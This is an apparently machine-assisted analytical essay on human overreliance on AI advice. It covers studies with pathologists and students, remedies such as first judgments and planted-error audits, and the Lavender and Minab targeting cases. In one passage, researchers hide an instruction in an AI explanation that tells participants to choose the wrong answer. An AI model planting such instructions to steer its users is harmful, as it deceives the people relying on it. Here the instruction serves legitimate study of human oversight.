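If an expert first estimates 20%, the model estimates 60% and the expert settles on 40%, the weight of advice is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The value can also be negative if the person moves away from the advice, or above 1 if they go past it. Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always stays between 0 and 1:

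normalized weight = distance moved ÷ (distance moved + distance still separating the final estimate from the advice)

In the example, this is again 20 ÷ (20 + 20) = 0.5. The experts averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant rise.

The normalized version ignores the direction of movement. An expert who moved from 20% to 10%, away from the advice, would still score 10 ÷ (10 + 50) = 0.17. People rarely give the same estimate twice, so some of the measured weight may be ordinary inconsistency. However, in a separate statistical model that accounts for direction, the advice also had more weight with the countdown (0.48) than without it (0.41).

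The rise from 0.48 to 0.54 covers both good and bad advice, so it doesn't show that hurried experts accepted wrong advice more often. The model's help reduced the experts' average error from 15.3 to 12.2 percentage points with the countdown, and from 13.6 to 11.7 without it.

To isolate the effect of wrong advice, Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25% tumor cells, the minimum a tissue sample needs for a type of DNA test. They counted the cases in which an expert's estimate was on the correct side of the threshold when working alone, but on the wrong side with the model's advice, which was also on the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) in each condition, with and without the countdown. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points, compared with 19.4), but the errors varied widely and the researchers did not test the difference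 for significance.

The 7% figure also understates how often wrong advice misleads experts, because it is a share of all estimates, including those where the model was right or the expert was already wrong. In another 29 cases, correct advice moved an expert to the correct side of the threshold. Experts who crossed the threshold to agree with the model were therefore wrong more often than right, even though the model made their estimates more accurate on average.

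Unrepresentative training data probably caused many of the model's errors. The researchers had trained it on one collection of breast cancer images, and the test images came from that collection and two others. The model was highly accurate on only about half of the test images. Like the experiments with aliens, the study measured whether people reject wrong advice, which they can do without finding out that a model depends on bad data. It did not measure whether the experts noticed which kinds of image the model handled badly.

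### The time it takes to read an explanation

The pathologists' screen also showed the cells the model had detected and some example images, which would be hard to examine in ten seconds. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) measured how long people spend on explanations when nobody hurries them. The study analyzed data from 283 people who predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15.

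One group saw only the AI's suggestion. The others also saw how much each fact about the student had contributed to it, shown as colored highlights, a bar chart or text. People took 1.9 times as long to make their final choice with highlights as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with the chart and 4.0 times as long with the text. People took 54% as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed.

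In one case, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in the explanation telling people to pick the wrong answer. 87% of the participants who saw this case did not follow the instruction. The researchers first suspected that these people weren't trying, but participants who decided quickly were at least as accurate as those who took longer. All of them had already chosen the answer that the AI then suggested, so they had little reason to read on.

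Reading a model's explanation only after disagreeing with its advice saves time, but it is risky when the person and the model share a bias. A doctor who expects an 85-year-old to have pneumonia will often agree with a model that gives every old patient a high pneumonia score. The doctor would then have little reason to read an explanation showing that the score depended on age.

Spending longer on an explanation didn't reliably help people judge the advice. When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. People with no AI experience who read the text explanations switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). People with AI experience did better with the same text, switching 37% of the time when the AI was wrong and 51% when it was right. However, these subgroups were small, and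 the researchers compared them only informally.

Reading a model's explanations can take more time than an operator has. Suppose an operator has ten minutes for 60 cases and takes 5 seconds to respond to the model's advice alone, or 20 seconds with a text explanation. Reading every explanation would take 20 minutes. If the operator reads them in order until time runs out, 30 cases will get no decision. To decide all 60, the operator can read only 20 explanations (20 × 20 + 40 × 5 = 600 seconds). If the model is wrong in six cases and the operator chooses which explanations to read at random, they will read about two of the six that matter. This schedule also leaves no time to examine cases before seeing the advice.

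### Remedies that researchers have tested

Asking people for a first judgment before showing them the advice has the most support. Among people under time pressure in the second alien experiment, overreliance was 44% with this method and 59% when the advice came first. The method took 14 more seconds per alien, about a third longer, and scores were almost the same. People who reject bad advice still have to find the right answer themselves, and those who worked under time pressure without advice scored only 0.51 on average.

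Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. They list cognitive forcing, which includes asking for a first judgment, among the methods that helped people rely on advice appropriately. They found no effect from explanations that show important features or similar examples. However, 20 of the 22 studies used novices. A first judgment can also make people stubborn. In the study of university students, the longer people spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it.

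A system could save time by slowing down only the people who overrely on its advice. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tried this with the same kind of alien puzzles in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*. They first gave each participant two puzzles with deliberately wrong advice. The responses predicted with over 90% accuracy whether that person would be in the half of the group that overrelied most. Software then selected whether to show advice before a first judgment, after it or not at all. This improved accuracy among the people who overrelied and made little difference to the others. But the software had access to each puzzle's difficulty and the AI's uncertainty. In real use, a model that relies on a spurious signal may give high confidence scores when it is wrong.

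Showing explanations only for selected cases would also save time, but the evidence is less clear. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when a model was wrong and had low confidence, explanations reduced overreliance among people who don't particularly enjoy thinking hard and increased it among those who do. Showing explanations only when the model has low confidence could therefore increase overreliance among some operators, and it would miss confident errors. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports better results from adapting the assistance to a person's current trust in the model, which improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses at selected moments also reduced overreliance. A system that adapts to trust has to keep estimating it for each user.

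Rationing advice may itself increase reliance on it. In the second alien experiment, people working without a clock relied more on advice shown first if they were in the mixed group than if they always saw advice first. This effect did not appear among people working against the clock. The experiment rationed recommendations together with their explanations, so it doesn't show whether rationing explanations alone would have the same effect.

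To measure how many of a model's errors reviewers catch, managers can include cases they know the model got wrong. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

It takes work to plant good errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes inserting 100 errors into ten research papers to test AI reviewers. The first errors were so basic that the AI reviewers found them easily. To make harder ones, the researchers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. For example, they removed a sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. If planted errors are easier to spot than a model's real ones, the test will make reviewers look better than they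 are.

The test also needs many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20, the 95% interval for the true catch rate runs from roughly 30% to 70%. If the reviewer catches 50 of 100, it narrows to about 40% to 60%. At three planted errors per 60-case shift, reaching 100 would take more than 30 shifts. Reviewing planted cases also takes time away from real ones, and the system must prevent anyone from acting on the planted cases.

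Testers could plant cases that imitate a suspected flaw in the training data. For example, a hospital could add tags to X-rays of healthy patients and count how often radiologists accept the classifier's resulting diagnoses of disease. This would measure how well radiologists protect patients from the flaw, although they could reject every wrong diagnosis without noticing the tags.

### Proposals that still need testing

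Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, already recommends similar checks on human review. Its guidance, *Human review*, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information. It also calls for manageable caseloads and a written test plan with a sample size and acceptable error rates, but gives no evidence of how much these measures improve review.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes comparing the time reviewers take with the time available for each decision. Ghanem argues that if a competent reviewer needs more time than is available, the organization should not count that person's approval as oversight. Instead, someone should decide in advance which actions the system may take alone, and reviewers should check a sample afterwards. Ghanem predicts that when there are many cases, this would catch more errors than having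 a person approve each one, but reports no experiment. The proposal concerns software security and depends heavily on being able to undo mistakes, so it would be a poor fit for irreversible decisions.

Auditing the model before deployment would give the reviewer more time and let them see many cases at once. In the earlier hospital example, a model that used only a tag was wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients. An auditor with the true diagnoses could look at those errors together and see that all 25 healthy patients the model called diseased had a tag, while none of the 25 diseased patients it missed had one. A radiologist using the model would see the same 50 errors one at a time, scattered among 950 correct answers.

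None of the experiments described here directly compared an audit before deployment with review during use. An audit requires reliable diagnoses and expert time, and it may delay deployment by weeks. It can also miss faults that appear only in new conditions, so someone would have to repeat it when the model, the equipment or the patients changed.

Operators can help with these later audits by keeping the log that the ICO guidance calls for, which records every decision a reviewer overrides and the reason. A radiologist who rejects one diagnosis may not know that a tag caused it. But an auditor who sorts several months of rejected diagnoses could notice that most of the X-rays had a tag, then remove the tags and run the model again.

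## Approving targets in war

Israeli intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds approving some air strikes in Gaza, according to *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli publication +972 Magazine and its sister publication, Local Call. Six anonymous officers described a system called Lavender that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war that began in October 2023. The Israeli military denies using AI in this way.

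### How the ratings could inherit bad labels

Human Rights Watch (2024) studied a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a tool for finding militants. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or another built on the same technology. It used positive-unlabeled learning, a technique for cases where developers have labeled examples of only one class. The developers had a list of known militants, plus data about the rest of the population, which included civilians and any militants not yet identified. The software looked for features more common on the list than off it, and rated everyone by those features. Officers then chose the rating above which a person became a potential target.

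A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, gives examples of such features, including sharing a chat group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. But one of the officers told +972 that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. So a feature that helped identify militants in peacetime may be poor evidence once civilians are fleeing air strikes.

Some of the labels may also have been wrong. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data counted civil defense workers as Hamas operatives. Suppose a list of 1,000 operatives includes 200 such workers, who all share a pattern of phone calls that nobody else on the list has. If 1% of the population has this pattern, it is 20 times as common on the list as in the population, so the software would treat it as strong evidence that someone is a militant. If the developers removed the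 200 workers from the list, the software would treat the same pattern as evidence that someone is not a militant.

### What the 90% figure measured

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The military then allowed officers to act on Lavender's output without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the system had marked someone. With a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been marked in error.

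The sample was large enough for a rough estimate. If it included 300 people, the 95% interval would run from about 87% to 93%. But the estimate applies only to the threshold in use at the time, and a senior officer, identified as B., said that officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets. Suppose 10,000 people are above the original threshold, 90% of them correctly marked, and a lower threshold adds 10,000 more, 60% of them correctly marked. Overall accuracy would fall to 75%. The military would have needed a new sample each time it changed the threshold.

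The check could also have missed the labeling problem, because being affiliated with Hamas is a looser standard than fighting for it. If the staff counted civil defense workers as operatives, as the training data did, they would have recorded wrongly flagging them as a success. Tests on the tobacco archive had the same problem when they used the original labels.

### What reviewers could see in 20 seconds

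B. said he used his 20 seconds to check that the target was a man, and that he did this dozens of times a day. The officers assumed that the armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check can't identify a civilian man who was marked by mistake. The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked men who had the same name as a militant, or who were using a phone that had once belonged to one.

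The check could have revealed more if someone had counted the women it found. Suppose reviewers find 40 women among 1,000 people the system marked. If the system's errors fall equally on men and women, it probably marked about 40 men by mistake too. The number could be higher, since some groups the system confused with militants, such as police officers, are probably mostly men.

A reviewer would have needed the underlying intelligence, such as evidence of who was currently using the phone, to catch an individual error. If checking it took an hour per review, 37,000 reviews would occupy 100 officers for 37 ten-hour days. At 20 seconds per review, they would take about 206 hours in total.

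Even a careful review of one person might not have exposed poor training data. The reviewer might have been told, perhaps accurately, that the man's calls resembled those of known operatives, but not that some of those "operatives" were civil defense workers. An auditor could have found this out by reading the training list and the definition of an operative behind it, or by sorting a sample of marked people by occupation. The developers could then have directly measured how much the system relied on those labels by removing the civil defense workers from the list, retraining the model and counting how many people dropped below the threshold.

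Human Rights Watch calls the data behind Lavender's ratings technically impossible to scrutinize. That is a fair description for an officer who has 20 seconds to approve a target, but it is too strong for developers who have the training list and can retrain the model.

### What the Israeli military disputes

In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), the Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

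The first denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which a senior officer described software that rates people by their similarity to known militants. +972 reports that he also credited it with identifying Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. But he emphasized that people make the final decisions, and the presentation can't show how officers used Lavender two years after those identifications.

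The officers' accounts and the statement about independent examination could both be true, because a directive may require a check that officers don't carry out. The 20-second reviews and the 90% figure both rest on anonymous testimony. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, notes that outsiders can't fully assess such claims without access to the military's systems.

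### An outdated record in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a US missile struck an elementary school in the city of Minab. The strike killed nearly 200 people, including an estimated 120 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Other reports put the total at more than 150. The database American planners use to develop targets listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

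The site had once been part of a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that satellite images showed a playground, as well as walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the compound. In 2019, an intelligence analyst noted changes at the site in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the targeting database. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but no one corrected the entry, and planners were using seven-year-old images.

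These findings are preliminary and come mostly from anonymous accounts of a Pentagon investigation. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says officials intended to delay the investigation's report until after the elections. President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States was to blame.

The role of AI is in dispute. American planners were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps prepare target lists. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, summarizing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Pentagon investigators named overreliance on AI as one of several causes. Some staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Palantir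 replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Former officials quoted in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) also say that the military's AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do.

Both accounts can be true, because software can work as designed while its users rely on it for a check that nobody built it to perform. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. None of the reporting establishes that an AI system chose the school by itself.

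### Why testing a classifier would not have found the school

The Minab entry was a wrong record, like the penicillin allergy filed under the wrong patient. Suppose a classifier had ranked the site as an important target because the database called it a naval facility. A feature attribution would have shown that the ranking depended mostly on the database entry, a sensible input for such a model. In a counterfactual test, changing the entry to "school" would have lowered the score, as it should. The model would have passed both tests and still recommended a strike on a school.

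The age and source of the record would have been more useful. A reviewer who saw that the newest image was seven years old would have had a reason to request another. A rule for flagging old records should use the date of the evidence, because someone may have opened or copied an entry last month without checking a new image.

Most sites recorded as military bases years ago are still military bases, so a record's age is only a warning that it may be wrong. The Los Angeles Times reports that some American targeting data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Checking every old record is slow. The military began updating several thousand targets in North Korea in 2017, and the work took more than a year. A commander with thousands of old records and a few weeks to prepare could postpone strikes on those sites, or start by checking the ones closest to civilians. Software could help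 by comparing each record with public maps. The school in Minab operated openly, so this comparison might have flagged it for a person to examine.

The military also had civilian harm mitigation teams, which map the surroundings of targets and assess whether civilians are present. But the Pentagon had cut these teams, and Zee News reports that none of their members reviewed the Minab site before the attack.

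### What the rules require of the person who approves

American targeting doctrine makes military commanders responsible for the decision to strike, and requires them and their planners to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. Commanders may also order target vetting, an optional step in which officials re-examine the intelligence, including any new images and any disagreement about what the target is. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. The newspaper reports that Central Command vetted targets before attacking Iran, so ordering vetting was evidently not enough to protect the school.

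The main international rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians, and it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but both accept that they must distinguish fighters from civilians.

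None of these rules mentions explanations of an AI system's output. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether the duties imply a need for them.

### The argument that commanders need explanations

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, argues that they do in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). His argument has four steps:

1. A commander must distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and take precautions, which include verifying the target.
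2. Each duty calls for a person's judgment of the facts. For example, Canada requires an honest and reasonable expectation that an attack will contribute to the operation, and Germany holds that nobody can calculate military advantage in the abstract.
3. A commander can't make these judgments about an AI system's recommendation without knowing what information led to it and how the system weighed that information.
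4. Neural networks conceal this basis. Militaries keep the details secret, few people have the technical knowledge to follow them, and the calculations don't correspond to human reasoning.

Sullivan concludes that militaries should make explainability a priority again, after several years in which official statements have given it less attention.

The third step is the weakest because "basis" can mean either the evidence about the target, such as a recent photograph, or the model's reasons for recommending it. A commander clearly needs the evidence, but one who has current images of a military base can verify the target without knowing how the software ranked it. The model's reasons become essential only when the commander has no other information to rely on, as the officers described with Lavender.

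In Minab, an explanation of the model's output would have been of little use to anyone who didn't know how old the evidence was. Estimates of civilian harm have the same problem. Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently published by mistake. The population figures for Gaza in that data matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used these figures. If planners used them to estimate casualties, an explanation that showed a district's population would have helped only someone who knew how old the figure was.

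Sullivan criticizes a 2023 US-led declaration on military AI for requiring transparent and auditable data sources and documentation but not an explainable model. The declaration's requirement may be more useful than an explainable model for finding bad data.

His fourth step also creates a problem for his conclusion. If people can't understand a neural network's calculations however much they know, an explanation can only be an approximation, and the commander needs some way to tell whether it is a good one. Using simpler models would fit his argument better than adding explanations to complex ones, although the simpler models might be less accurate.

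### The argument that explanations are for engineers

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion:

1. To use a weapon responsibly, a soldier needs to know when it will work and when it will fail.
2. Soldiers learn this through training and long experience with one system. The handler of a combat dog can predict what it will do without access to its mind, and usually does so better than an animal psychologist who has never met it.
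3. Explanations add little in combat. Short ones leave out factors that matter, and there is no time to read long ones. They can also mislead. Wood cites a case in which nearly identical heatmaps accompanied the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" for the same picture of a dog.
4. Explanations may create false assurance. A military might treat them as a "check box" that makes a system acceptable, and then put less effort into training the people who use it.

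Wood therefore sees explanations as tools for the engineers who design AI systems and investigate their failures. In support, he cites Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American warship USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. Wood attributes the mistake to overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and poor communication between units, none of which an explanation of the software would have fixed.

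The JAMA study of clinicians supports the claim that explanations add little for users. The evidence for false assurance is weaker, because the clinicians did no worse with heatmaps than without them. Wood offers an argument and an analogy for false assurance, but no experiment.

The dog analogy depends on feedback. A handler sees what the dog does and learns from its mistakes, but an officer who approves a bombing may never find out whether the man it killed was a militant. Without that feedback, officers can come to trust a system through experience even though nobody has tested whether they should. B. said that officers checked Lavender's output more carefully at first and stopped once they believed it was usually right.

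Predicting errors may not prevent them either. The officers knew that Lavender confused militants with people who had inherited their phones, and that it marked more police and civil defense workers at a lower threshold. By their account, they approved targets anyway because the military had decided to accept a certain share of mistakes. Wood assumes that militaries act in good faith and set their systems to avoid marking civilians, even if they miss more real targets. If the officers' account is accurate, that assumption was wrong in Gaza, and neither better explanations nor better training would have made up for it.

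Sullivan's argument therefore best supports requiring evidence about the target, while Wood's best supports not relying on explanations of the model to provide that evidence. A reviewer could have the date and source of each piece of intelligence, and enough time to check it, without an explanation of the model's calculations. Engineers and auditors would still need explanations to look for bad training data.

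### Failures that are certain but hard to foresee

Training can prepare soldiers only for failures that someone has thought of. In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel (2021) argues that some failures of autonomous military systems are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". These systems need data that are complete, accurate, relevant and similar to the data used to develop and test them. Such data are hard to collect in war because conditions change quickly and the enemy tries to deceive.

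Even if bad data rarely cause a wrong strike, at least one becomes nearly certain when there are enough targets. Suppose each target has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being struck wrongly because of bad data, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong strike in 1,000 targets is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor. At the same error rate, 13,000 targets would produce about 13 wrong strikes, with about a two in a million chance of none. Real errors may also come in groups, because one outdated source can affect many records.

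Wood responds to this kind of worry by arguing that human soldiers are unpredictable too, since nobody knows in advance what they will encounter. He thinks we should ask whether we can predict what a system will do in a given situation. But in the Air Force trial described earlier, a program kept reporting 90% confidence while getting most answers wrong on data from a new sensor. Its users could have predicted the failure only if they had known that the new data differed from the training data in a way that would affect its accuracy.

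The Minab error was easier to anticipate than the failures Holland Michel describes, and it occurred in a process where people approved the targets. Perhaps only one analyst knew that this particular entry was wrong, and the analyst's remark never reached the commanders. But the US Government Accountability Office had reported in 2020 that the targeting database had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. Commanders could have guarded against outdated entries by requiring recent images before any strike on a fixed site, without knowing which entry was actually a school.
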